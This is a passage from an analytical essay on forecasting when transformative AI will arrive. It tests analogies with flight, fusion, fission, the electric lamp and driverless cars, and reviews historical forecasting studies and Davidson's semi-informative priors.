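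A similarity between two cases can even weaken the conclusion drawn from comparing them. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might also exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but early Mars was more likely to have life because cold makes life harder.

The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two requirements for an analogy, instead of a count of similarities. First, there must be a clear connection in the source case between the shared features and the feature the arguer wants to carry over. Bartha calls this connection prior association. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case, with no critical difference between the two cases. A difference is critical only if it removes something the connection depends on.

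Geometry provides a clean example. Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. Someone might guess that among boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. That squares look like cubes is a poor reason for the guess, but the proof supplies a good one. If a rectangle has sides *a* and *b*, the perimeter fixes *a* + *b*, and two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. For a box with sides *a*, *b* and *c*, the surface area fixes *ab* + *bc* + *ca*, and the volume *V* satisfies

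*V*² = (*ab*) × (*bc*) × (*ca*)

Three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have the largest product when they are equal, so the guess is right. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, but none of the differences affects the step the proof relies on.

People often argue that AI must be near because several capable teams are working on it, as with flight around 1900. This argument already has trouble with prior association. The Wrights succeeded because they had learned to control a glider and could build a light engine. They learned from some of the other experimenters, but the number of teams did not make their machine fly. Kokotajlo's version is better because it replaces the number of teams with engine power, which has an obvious connection to flight. His critics then have to find a critical difference between engines and computing power.

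The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each sound analogy depends on a particular fact that covers both cases. Galileo inferred mountains on the Moon from points of light beyond the edge of the sunlit area, and his inference was sound because shadows form there in the same way as on Earth. Engineers can similarly compare Ader's machine with the Wrights' because the same formula gives the power each needed. No known formula connects computing power to transformative AI, so anyone who applies the lesson of the engine to AI is relying on an observed trend.

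An analogy may show only that an idea deserves to be taken seriously, or it may make the idea more probable by some amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it is hard to translate between these two kinds of support. Kokotajlo's comparison offers the first kind by showing that the brain's complexity does not rule out an early date. Brooks's comparison likewise shows that a long wait is possible, but neither comparison gives a forecaster a probability for 2030.

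### Comparing whole periods

The same invention may take ten years in one period and forty in another because the surrounding society is different. Joseph Martino, an engineer who wrote the textbook *Technological Forecasting for Decision Making*, therefore recommended comparing two periods on nine dimensions: technological, economic, managerial, political, social, cultural, intellectual, ethical and ecological. The list is mostly useful for catching factors that an engineer would leave out.

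Kokotajlo's graph of engine power covers only the technological dimension. Flight in 1900 and AI in 2026 look very different on the economic and managerial dimensions. The Wrights paid for their own experiments and employed one mechanic, while the leading AI laboratories are large companies with paying customers. Politics matters more for fusion, where American planners in 1976 knew roughly which machines they wanted to build, but Congress never paid for most of them. The intellectual dimension covers educated people's beliefs about what is possible, such as Newcomb's doubts about flying machines, and the cultural dimension covers what the wider public values. Either can draw people to a problem or keep them away from it.

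Martino's nine headings help a forecaster find differences between eras, but not decide which ones matter. Bartha's second requirement helps with that. For example, AI and flight differ on the ecological dimension, because data centres use a great deal of electricity and the Wrights' workshop used very little. That difference is critical only if a shortage of power would hold AI back.

Careful comparisons of this kind have mostly addressed what happens after a technology arrives. *The Railroad and the Space Program*, edited by the historian Bruce Mazlish in 1965, used nineteenth-century railways to think about the effects of spaceflight. In *Forecasting the future of technology by analogy*, Schnaars (2009) examined two of the twentieth century's longest-running attempts to predict the spread of a new technology from that of an older one, and concluded that both analogies misled forecasters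 more than they helped. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but both comparisons had seemed natural enough for forecasters to keep using them for a long time.

### A test of structured analogies

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested whether experts forecast better when they have to use analogies systematically. They suspected that people normally think of one case that supports what they already believe and then stop looking. In their procedure, an expert lists as many similar cases as possible, rates each one's similarity to the target from 0 to 10, and notes the outcome it implies. The organizer, rather than the expert, then forecasts the outcome implied by the highest-rated case.

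The experts read short descriptions of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, and chose from three to six possible outcomes for each. In one conflict, artists occupied a gallery to demand money from their government. In another, a country threatened to bomb a dam that its neighbour had built upstream. The working paper *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) gives the number of forecasts.

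| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | – | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled only one | 53 | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled two or more | 44 | 56% |

The percentages are averages across the eight conflicts. When an expert knew two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60 percent of forecasts were correct, but only 23 forecasts met both conditions.

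Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. Green and Armstrong used a permutation test to check whether this could be luck. If the two methods were equally good, each of the eight differences could as easily have gone the other way, which gives 256 possible sets of results. Eleven of these favour analogies at least as strongly as the real results do, so the probability of so strong a result by chance is about 4 percent. The size of the gain is less certain, because most of it came from the dam and a pay dispute in professional sport. Without those two conflicts, the average advantage falls from about 14 percentage points to about 5.

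Experts were also not assigned to the methods at random, and 44 of the 106 "unaided" forecasts came from people who had been asked for analogies but could not think of any. Those 44 were slightly more accurate than the other unaided forecasts, so including them did not make analogies look better. But experts who can recall several similar disputes may simply know more about disputes.

Experts with five or more years of experience in conflict management did no better than those with less, and discussing the case with colleagues didn't help. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own analogies. Only 25 percent of those forecasts were correct, whereas applying the rule to the same analogies would have been correct 45 percent of the time.

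The gain may not carry over to technology, for several reasons. The experts chose from a short list of outcomes that did not specify timing, while someone forecasting how close a technology is has to give a date. Strikes and takeovers happen often, so many experts had lived through similar ones, but nobody has lived through several transformative technologies. Conflicts also depend on what people decide, and people in similar positions often decide alike, whereas a technology can be held up by physical problems that bargaining can't solve, such as a missing material or an unstable plasma. Unaided experts were also so close to chance that their forecasts were easy to improve on. In an earlier study of sales promotions, which Green and Armstrong cite, forecasts from a similar method were no more accurate than those of an experienced buyer.

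An anecdote from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman is closer to the problem of timing. Kahneman's team was writing a school curriculum, and its members expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, who had long experience with such projects, how similar ones had gone. About 40 percent of the teams had given up, and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's own team ended up taking eight years. The expert had known about the earlier projects when he made his own optimistic forecast, but had not thought to use them. He also had many comparable projects to draw on, which AI forecasters do not.

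### Six cases side by side

The table compares the six earlier technologies. The last column gives the time from when an observer could see several teams at work to the first success. The successes are a clear sentence sent by telephone, Edison's carbon lamp, the flights at Kitty Hawk, the Chicago reactor, a fusion gain above one, and paid rides in driverless taxis.

| Case | Independence of the teams | Measurable binding constraint | Proof that it was possible | Feedback from trials | Goal | Years |
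|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Low | No, an idea was missing | Partial, from Reis's instrument | Minutes | Clear | 2 (1874–1876) |
| Electric lamp | Moderate | Partly: vacuum, but few saw the need for high resistance | Yes, short-lived lamps | Hours | Shifted from a light to a lamp that a power station could supply | 34 (1845–1879) |
| Powered flight | Low, except for Ader and Maxim | Partly: engine power, but not control | Yes, birds | Seconds for gliders, years for large machines | Clear | 13 (1890–1903) |
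| Fission reactor | Low at first, higher under wartime secrecy | Yes, the neutron multiplication *k* | No | Weeks, with small test piles | Exact | Under 4 (1939–1942) |
| Fusion | Low, especially after 1969 | Yes, the triple product | Yes, the Sun and the hydrogen bomb | Moments for each shot, years for each new machine | Exact for gain, loose for a power station | 70 (1952–2022) |
| Driverless cars | Low | No agreed measure | Yes, human drivers | Quick for common failures, millions of miles for rare ones | Loose and shifting | 16 (2004–2020) |

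The teams' independence hardly distinguishes the cases, because teams learned from one another in nearly all of them. Being able to measure the constraint didn't reliably mean a short wait either. Fission and fusion had the best measures, but fission took less than four years and fusion took seventy. Good measures did help people forecast. Compton's date for the Chicago reactor was only two months off because Fermi's team could track *k*, and fusion researchers could use the triple product to see how far they had to go, even when they couldn't say how long it would take.

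Technologies with a working example to point to seem, if anything, to have taken longer. Birds showed that flight was possible, the Sun showed that fusion was, and human drivers showed that driving was, yet flight, fusion power and self-driving cars took 13, 70 and 16 years. The nuclear reactor had no such example and came quickly. This is likely because a working example in nature attracts people to a problem long before they have the means to solve it.

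Quick feedback and a clear goal best match which inventions had short waits. Bell could hear at once whether his instrument worked, and Fermi could build a small pile, measure it and try again with purer graphite. Fusion researchers often waited years for the next machine. Lamp makers also had fast feedback, since a bad lamp burned out the same day, but it helped them little while vacuum pumps were poor. Quick trials seem to shorten the wait only once the other prerequisites are available.

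The choice of standard also explains part of the pattern. Bell had to transmit only one intelligible sentence and Fermi had to produce only a brief, weak chain reaction, while a driverless taxi had to work thousands of times with strangers inside. Fission would have taken 15 years, about as long as driverless taxis, if the standard had been supplying electricity to a grid, which a Soviet power station did in 1954. Flight would have taken 24 years, until 1914, if the standard had been carrying paying passengers on a timetable.

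Six chosen cases can suggest a pattern but cannot establish one. Suppose three of the six waits count as short, and a feature that has nothing to do with waiting is present in three cases. There are 20 ways to pick three cases out of six, so the feature has a 5 percent chance of matching the short waits exactly. With five such features, independent of one another, the chance that at least one matches is

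1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

The real chance of a spurious match is even higher, because many entries in the table were judgment calls made by someone who already knew the outcomes.

### AI on the same features

AI laboratories share methods, staff and ideas much as the driverless-car companies did. Past cases in which groups worked with little independence include both short and long waits, so low independence gives little reason to move a forecast in either direction.

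Computing power is easy to measure, and for years developers have built better models by using more of it. It is much less clear whether it is the binding constraint. Fermi knew that *k* had to exceed one, but nobody knows how much computing power transformative AI needs. Flight is the closest match, because experimenters could weigh an engine but could not quantify control.

Human brains prove that general intelligence is possible, but not that language models can reach it, let alone at a price employers would pay. Similarly, birds did not prove that a steam engine could lift a man. Other technologies with natural examples took a long time to develop, so the example of the brain makes eventual success more likely but does not make success soon much more likely.

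Feedback in AI comes faster for some tasks than for others. A computer can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code within seconds. For other work, such as choosing a research direction or running a business, it can take months to find out whether a decision was good. A new training run for a large model also takes months, which is much faster than building a tokamak but far slower than flying a glider down a hill again.

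AI is hard to forecast mainly because forecasts don't share a clear goal. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), most methods mainly predict when somebody will demonstrate a capability, and fewer predict when it will come into use or change society. The review attributes some of the apparent disagreement between technical and economic forecasts to this difference. A system could pass every test in a Metaculus question and still have little effect on the economy. Forecasts of driverless cars had the same problem.

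There is also no agreed date from which to count the wait. If visible parallel effort began in 2023, when several companies were trying to match GPT-4, AI has had about as long as physicists had between the first neutron counts and the Chicago reactor. If it began with the first AI researchers in 1956, AI has had seventy years, like fusion research. The later date is better for large language models, but someone who doubts that language models are the right approach has good reason to use the earlier one.

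### The case for flight

The best argument that AI resembles flight is that both depended on a key component developed for another purpose. The Wrights could build a light engine because car makers had already developed the technology. Chip makers developed fast graphics processors largely for video games, and AI researchers found that these made large neural networks practical. In both fields, people who had failed for decades with weak equipment began to get results soon after the equipment improved.

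Extra power also made up for poor design. Santos-Dumont had much less control over his 1906 airplane than the Wrights had over theirs, but he had nearly five times as much power per kilogram and flew anyway. AI developers have likewise got good results from fairly simple methods by using more computing power. On this view, the remaining weaknesses of AI models are like the Wrights' trouble with turning, which a movable rudder fixed within a year.

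The best candidate for AI's missing control is reliability, and METR's curve allows a rough estimate of how long that might take. If *β* is 1, the tasks that a model completes 99 percent of the time are 99 times shorter than those it completes half the time. If the time horizon doubles every *D* months and the curve keeps its shape, success on a given task should rise from 50 to 99 percent in

*D* × log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 *D*

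months. With a doubling every four months, that is a little over two years. With a doubling every seven months, it is nearly four. If this is right, poor reliability would delay AI only briefly.

The estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape, which nobody has established for success rates that high. The comparison also makes the target look easier than it is. Nobody would have called the Wrights' flights of 1903 transformative, and airlines did not carry more people across the Atlantic than ships until the late 1950s. Transformative AI could still be a long way off if AI in 2026 is where flight was in 1903, or it could be near if AI is closer to the jet airliners of the 1950s. The analogy does not help a forecaster choose between the two.

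### The case for fusion or driverless cars

Fusion is the strongest case against trusting a trend, because the steady rise in the triple product stopped when no government built the next, larger machine in time. AI progress also depends partly on larger and more expensive training runs, so it could slow if investors stopped paying for them.

Fusion and AI raise money differently. Fusion researchers had no electricity to sell, so they depended on governments to keep funding them. AI companies sell each new model, and if it earns enough they can pay for the next. This difference weakens the comparison with fusion after 1980, when money was short, but not with fusion in the 1960s, when the main obstacle was physics nobody understood. Language models may have a hidden problem of that kind, such as an inability to learn from as little data as people do, a possibility Kokotajlo himself raised.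 The steady rise in test scores is some evidence against a hidden obstacle, but fusion researchers in 1990 could also have pointed to a steady rise in their results.

Driverless cars match AI on all five features in the table. In both fields, teams share methods, nobody has agreed on which measure counts, people already do the job, feedback on rare failures is slow, and the goal keeps moving. But Bartha warned against this kind of count. The match matters only if AI will be held up, as the cars were, by a long series of rare failures that demonstrations do not reveal. Models did worse in Epoch AI's trial of office work than their time horizons suggested, as one would expect if AI had the same problem.

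If the comparison holds, the delay between a first demonstration and wide use could be long. Eleven years passed between the first solo ride in a self-driving car on public roads and a Waymo service in more than ten cities. Some of the reasons for that delay do not apply to AI models, because Waymo had to buy cars and map each city, while a company can copy a working model onto new computers in hours. A programmer can also test code written by an AI model before anyone uses it, whereas a driving mistake can immediately cause a crash that nobody can undo. The comparison is therefore strongest for work in which an error does harm at once or stays hidden, such as medical treatment or running a power grid, and weakest for software.

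Transformative AI would need to do a great deal of both kinds of work, so driverless cars are a better guide to it than flight, though flight is the better guide to when AI will automate programming. The two comparisons also lead to different predictions for the next few years. If METR's curve keeps its shape and the horizon doubles every four months from 16 hours in May 2026, the best models should complete 16-hour tasks 99 percent of the time by about August 2028. If they still fail one in ten of those tasks by then, AI will look more like driverless cars, even for software.

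## What past timing cannot tell a forecaster

In 1922 William Ogburn thought it was too difficult to predict with any precision when an invention is due. Fifteen years later he was in charge of *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937), a US government report on the inventions that would change American life over the next 10 to 25 years. His colleague S. Colum Gilfillan wrote the chapter on how to predict inventions. Both men believed that inventions owe more to accumulated culture than to genius, so the report shows how well that theory worked as a basis for forecasts.

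### The method of 1937

Gilfillan had studied forecasting for years, and had written his 1920 master's thesis on successful social prophecy (Ballandonne 2017, *On Geniuses and Heroes*). He saw an invention as "an evolution, rather than a series of creations". If inventions come from many small improvements, a forecaster can extend the trend without knowing who will make the next improvement.

The forecasts also relied on the delay between the origin of an invention and its readiness for sale. Godin (2010), in *Innovation Without the Word*, reports that Ogburn and Gilfillan put the median delay at 33 years, though cases ranged from two years to several hundred. Gilfillan also gave an average for each step.

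| Step | Average years |
|---|---|
| First idea to first working machine or patent | 176 |
| Working machine to first practical use | 24 |
| Practical use to commercial success | 14 |
| Commercial success to important use | 12 |

Ogburn concluded that most of the inventions that would influence the next generation already existed, so a forecaster could pick out the important ones and work out their social effects while there was still time to plan. This makes sense for the last three steps, which took about 50 years on average. But the step that ends with the first working machine took 176 years on average, and an average that long is almost no help in predicting whether such a machine will appear in the next ten years.

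Gilfillan's most useful idea was that a forecaster can predict a function more safely than a device. He wrote of "functionally equivalent inventions", which included different means of reaching the same goal. His example was flying in fog. Science News' *Patent Claims Television Can Land Plane in Fog* (1936) described one proposal. Time reported another, by John Hays Hammond Jr., who planned to use radio signals, a television transmitter and an accurate model of the airport to let a pilot "see" the hidden field. Other inventors wanted to clear the fog with electricity or heat.

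If there are *m* possible solutions, and each has an independent probability *q* of working by a given date, the probability that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

If twenty independent solutions each have a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 88 percent. Someone who bets on a single solution has only a 10 percent chance of being right.

Gilfillan was right about fog. Radio beams and radar made landing in poor visibility much safer during the 1940s, and most of the rival schemes faded away, though some of them worked. Invention & Technology describes trials at Arcata between 1946 and 1949 in which burning diesel fuel cleared a gap in the fog almost a mile long in under five minutes. But even here it is hard to say when Gilfillan's prediction came true, because airliners could not land in really thick fog until automatic landing systems entered service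 in the 1960s and 1970s.

The calculation fails when the solutions share a missing prerequisite. Suppose all twenty also need a component that has a 30 percent chance of arriving in time. The chance of success falls from 88 to 26 percent, and no number of extra solutions can raise it above 30 percent. A forecaster using Gilfillan's rule therefore does better to count different methods than to count teams. Fifty groups that all build tokamaks offer less protection against failure than five groups whose methods have little in common.

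### How the predictions turned out

Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) lists 13 inventions that the committee thought "may soon be widely used". The table groups them by how widely Americans used them in 1962, the end of the report's 25-year period. The grouping is a rough judgement, and a stricter reader might move one or two inventions.

| Position in 1962 | Inventions |
|---|---|
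| Widely used | Mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, photoelectric cell, artificial fibres from cellulose, synthetic rubber, television, automobile trailer |
| Used, but much less than the report suggested | Prefabricated houses, facsimile transmission, aircraft that climb and land steeply |
| Hardly used | Petrol from coal, growing crops in trays of liquid |

Eight hits out of 13 is a good score, but the committee was mostly predicting that existing inventions would spread. The BBC had begun regular television broadcasts in 1936, and plastics and air conditioning were already decades old. The list omits nuclear power, antibiotics, radar, jet engines and electronic computers. Whittle and von Ohain were both working on jet engines in 1937, and several countries were secretly developing radar, so the committee missed at least two cases of parallel effort.

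Facsimile, which was meant to print a newspaper at home from a radio signal, was the most instructive of the failures. In a 1947 article quoted in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, Ogburn no longer knew how much it would be used. Newspapers delivered by post were cheap. Farmers had the most reason to want the machine because they waited longest for their papers, but many had no electricity. The device worked, so counting the teams that could build one would not have revealed these problems.

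Gilfillan (1964), in *Invention and the Patent System*, still listed the home radio newspaper and the prefabricated house among fundamental inventions that take very long to mature, along with television, the helicopter and the voice-operated typewriter. He blamed a lack of money, because American patents lasted 17 years and expired long before the early inventors could earn anything from wide use. His explanation may be right for some of these, but the voice-operated typewriter also needed far faster computers than anyone had in 1964, and good dictation software did not reach ordinary buyers until the 1990s.

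Larger collections of forecasts show lower accuracy. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that less than half had come true or were on the way. General technical expertise helped weakly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not help at all. Predictions about a technology's effects, which Ogburn thought forecasters should study, were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

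*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed a hundred innovations that, in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely. Fewer than half arrived by 2000, but about 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right. In those fields, a few measurable quantities, such as the cost of a calculation, improved steadily for decades, so forecasters had a trend to extend. AI depends on the same kind of hardware, which is a reason to expect forecasts about it to be better than average. But that 80 percent covers many separate products, so it does not directly apply to one system that does almost everything.

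### Failures that nobody recorded

Ogburn included the high failure rate of inventions among the obstacles to prediction, but he never compiled a list of failed inventions to compare with his list of 148 multiples. Such a list would be hard to compile because teams that fail often publish nothing, and companies that close throw away their papers.

Research on timing can disappear in the same way. Gilfillan prepared a list of 500 socially important inventions for the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who believed that bursts of innovation caused business cycles. According to Ballandonne, the list was never published, and Gilfillan suspected this was because it did not support Schumpeter's theory about timing. The only evidence for that motive is Gilfillan's suspicion, but a copy of the list was still in his archive decades later.

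Without a record of failures, nobody can say how often several teams work on a technology that is still far off. That rate is the lower term of the likelihood ratio, and a small calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20 percent probability that a technology will arrive within ten years, then notices several serious teams at work. Suppose also that 55 percent of technologies that are this close have several teams. If *x* is the share of distant technologies that have several teams, the new probability is

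(0.20 × 0.55) / (0.20 × 0.55 + 0.80 × *x*)

| Share of distant technologies with several teams (*x*) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the technology is near |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 22% |

All these inputs are illustrative. The 55 percent is Potter's figure for parallel effort, which is probably too high for this purpose, and the 20 percent is only a starting point. The same observation nearly triples the forecaster's confidence in the first row but barely changes it in the third, and no historical data show which row is closest to the truth. If distant technologies attract several teams more often than near ones, as might happen when a field's large promise makes it fashionable, *x* exceeds 0.55 and the forecaster should become less confident.

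If the true value of *x* is 0.3, a researcher needs about 80 independent cases to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. Even then, the final probability could range from about 26 to 41 percent. Fusion, the electric lamp and early AI each supply one case, or perhaps a few, and people remember them because they are famous.

Old forecasts partly solve this problem, because forecasters chose the technologies before knowing which would succeed. A historian could count the teams working in 1967 on each of Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations, then compare the innovations that arrived with those that did not. Both terms of the ratio would then come from the same list. The result would still be biased, because Kahn and Wiener picked innovations they thought very likely, and people probably find a technology more likely when they can see others working on it.

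### Judging nearness once the outcome is known

Even with a complete record, somebody would have to judge how close each team had looked at the time, and people do this badly once they know what happened, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how probable each of four outcomes had been. People who weren't told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about 34 percent. Those who read the same account with an added sentence saying the British had won put it at about 57 percent.

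The effect didn't depend on the ending being true. Fischhoff told a third group that the Gurkhas had won, and they gave that outcome about a 38 percent chance, compared with 21 percent from people who read no ending. All the groups had the same facts about the war. Being told an outcome seems to change which facts people consider important.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. An engineer's memory of having been sure that a breakthrough was close is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have known it was.

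These experiments measured probability, not time, but calling a technology near means saying that it would probably arrive soon. Someone who knows that Edison succeeded in 1879 will tend to see the lamps of 1878 as more promising than they looked at the time, and Starr's lamp of 1845 as an obvious dead end. Both errors make parallel effort look like a better guide to how close an invention was than it really was.

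One remedy is to disguise the cases, as Green and Armstrong did with their conflicts, and ask engineers who don't know the outcome to rate how close each team was. This would be difficult for the airplane or the telephone, which any engineer would recognize. It might work for obscure inventions, which would also make a less biased sample.

### What old AI forecasts teach

Muehlhauser (2016) traced many well-known AI predictions back to their original sources and concluded that AI's history of failed hype was real but less extensive than people suppose. He did this for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was studying the risks of advanced AI, to check the common argument that AI researchers have always been too optimistic, so forecasters should discount what they predict now.

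The optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he named 1978 as the date for machines that could take over the hardest problems in science. By 1970 he expected a machine more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

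Other famous predictions were less extreme than people remember. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do within 20 years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable in other ways. It described a robot as able to explore the Moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

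The researchers did not all agree, either. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent thought it would take longer (figures are rounded). About three-fifths therefore gave dates that had passed by 2022.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow task. A search for published forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive found only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992, and all three were based on extrapolating computing power.

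The history of AI contains one main period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, followed by a long period in which experts said little about it. One episode is too few to show how much a forecaster should discount predictions made in 2026. But several laboratories were working on AI during the optimistic period, which makes it a clear case of parallel effort while human-level AI was still far away.

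Muehlhauser also found the available forecasts too narrow a sample to support strong conclusions. He had 65 predictions by individuals, and about 70 percent of them came from early AI scientists, from a close group of futurists who met online in the 1990s, or from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Like the lists of inventions, the collection includes what was easy to find. People connected to that futurist community had gathered the predictions, and people who knew more machine-learning researchers might have found different ones.

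In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a report that the AI methods of the day would not lead to human-like intelligence. Muehlhauser read the report and judged its criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He guessed that he would have found it persuasive at the time, but admitted that he could not be sure. He might have assumed that the experts who dismissed Dreyfus knew better, or he might never have read a report on computers by a philosopher.

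### Years and research effort

Even with a perfect record of how many years each past invention took, a forecaster could not apply those years directly to AI, because people put much less work into inventing in a year in 1880 than they do now. Gilfillan estimated that Americans' yearly effort on inventing rose 345-fold between 1880 and about 1960, which means it doubled roughly every nine and a half years. When effort keeps doubling at a steady rate, each doubling period contains about as much work as all the earlier years combined.

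Waits for inventions did not shrink in proportion to the growth in effort between 1880 and 1960. If they had, a thirty-year wait would have fallen to about a month. Gilfillan found that inventive output rose only 105-fold, so each unit of effort produced about 70 percent less than before. The larger effort was also spread over many more inventions. And some steps can't be shortened by adding people, because each depends on the one before. Fusion researchers, for example, could not learn how a larger tokamak would behave until somebody had built it.

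Forecasters can measure past timing in calendar years or researcher-years, but both are imperfect. If they count calendar years, they leave out the growth in research effort. Counting researcher-years instead means assuming that a thousand people can do in one year what one person does in a thousand. The right measure lies somewhere between the two and probably differs between technologies.

AI may change the conversion again, because it can do some of the research itself. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who was leading, so the figure needs an independent check.

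A quarter of the work is not the same as a quarter more progress. If AI does a share *s* of a project *a* times as fast as people would, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*a*)

If *a* is 10, the project goes about 1.3 times as fast when *s* is 26 percent and 5.3 times as fast when *s* is 90 percent. The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that nobody changes the project to suit the faster worker. The gain could be larger if a company uses AI to run many experiments that it would never have tried otherwise, or smaller if the experiments have to wait for the same chips.

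Forecasters disagree most about what happens if better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Suppose that AI capability takes four months to double, and each doubling takes 90 percent as long as the last. In this simple model, all future doublings would take only 40 months in total, so something outside the model would have to stop them. If each doubling instead takes 110 percent as long as the last, the tenth takes more than nine months and progress slows down. A small difference in the strength of the feedback therefore determines whether progress explodes or slows down, much as a small amount of impurity determined whether a graphite pile could sustain a chain reaction.

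Cunningham and colleagues found in 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet self-sustaining. If they are right, AI helps researchers but progress still depends on people and growing budgets. Their finding may not hold for long, since Anthropic's measure rose so quickly in six months. AI researchers cannot measure how close their loop is to sustaining itself as precisely as Fermi could with *k*.

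No earlier invention in the catalogues contributed much to its own development. If AI does so increasingly, past waiting times may overstate how long it will take, and nobody can use the same history to estimate by how much.

### A forecast that ignores signs of nearness

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy asked what someone should believe about AI before looking at how capable it has become. He considered AI that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. His method uses only how long people have been trying, the resources they have used, and rough base rates from other ambitious projects. Unlike the timing claim, it needs no record of how many teams were working on other technologies.

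The simplest version treats each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, as a trial that could have succeeded. Let *f* be the chance of success in the first year. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (1/*f* + *n*)

Each failure lowers the chance slightly, because it is evidence that the problem is hard. The chance of at least one success in the next *k* years is

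*k* / (1/*f* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Davidson's central value for *f* was 1 in 300. Sixty-four years had passed without success by the end of 2020, so the chance of success by the end of 2036 was 16/379, or about 4 percent.

He then replaced calendar years with research inputs, such as researcher-years or computing power. When inputs grow quickly, each year contains more trials, so the estimates rise. Taking all the versions together, his central estimate for 2036 was about 8 percent, and he considered values from 1 to 18 percent reasonable.

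The main criticism of the method is that *f* depends on the choice of reference class, and people can reasonably choose different ones. Davidson looked at technologies that serious scientific fields were trying to build, at inventions that transformed society, and at the rate at which mathematicians settle famous conjectures. It isn't obvious that human-level AI belongs with any of these. Sixty-four years of failure do little to bring estimates based on different values of *f* closer together. In the calendar-year version, a first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives about 9 percent by 2036, while 1 in 1,000 gives about 1.5 percent.

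The formula also treats a year of stagnation the same as a year of rapid progress. By the start of 2026 there were five more failures to count, and the calendar-year version gave a 2.6 percent chance for the following ten years. Someone who relied on the formula alone would have become slightly more pessimistic each year, even though in those five years language models went from producing paragraphs of plausible text to doing programming tasks that take people hours.

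Davidson did not intend anyone to rely on his 8 percent estimate alone. He left out signs of nearness so that forecasters could add them afterwards without counting them twice. Applied to his estimate, the three illustrative likelihood ratios for parallel effort would give about 32, 14 and 9 percent. To choose among these, a forecaster still needs to know how often several teams have worked on a technology that was far away.
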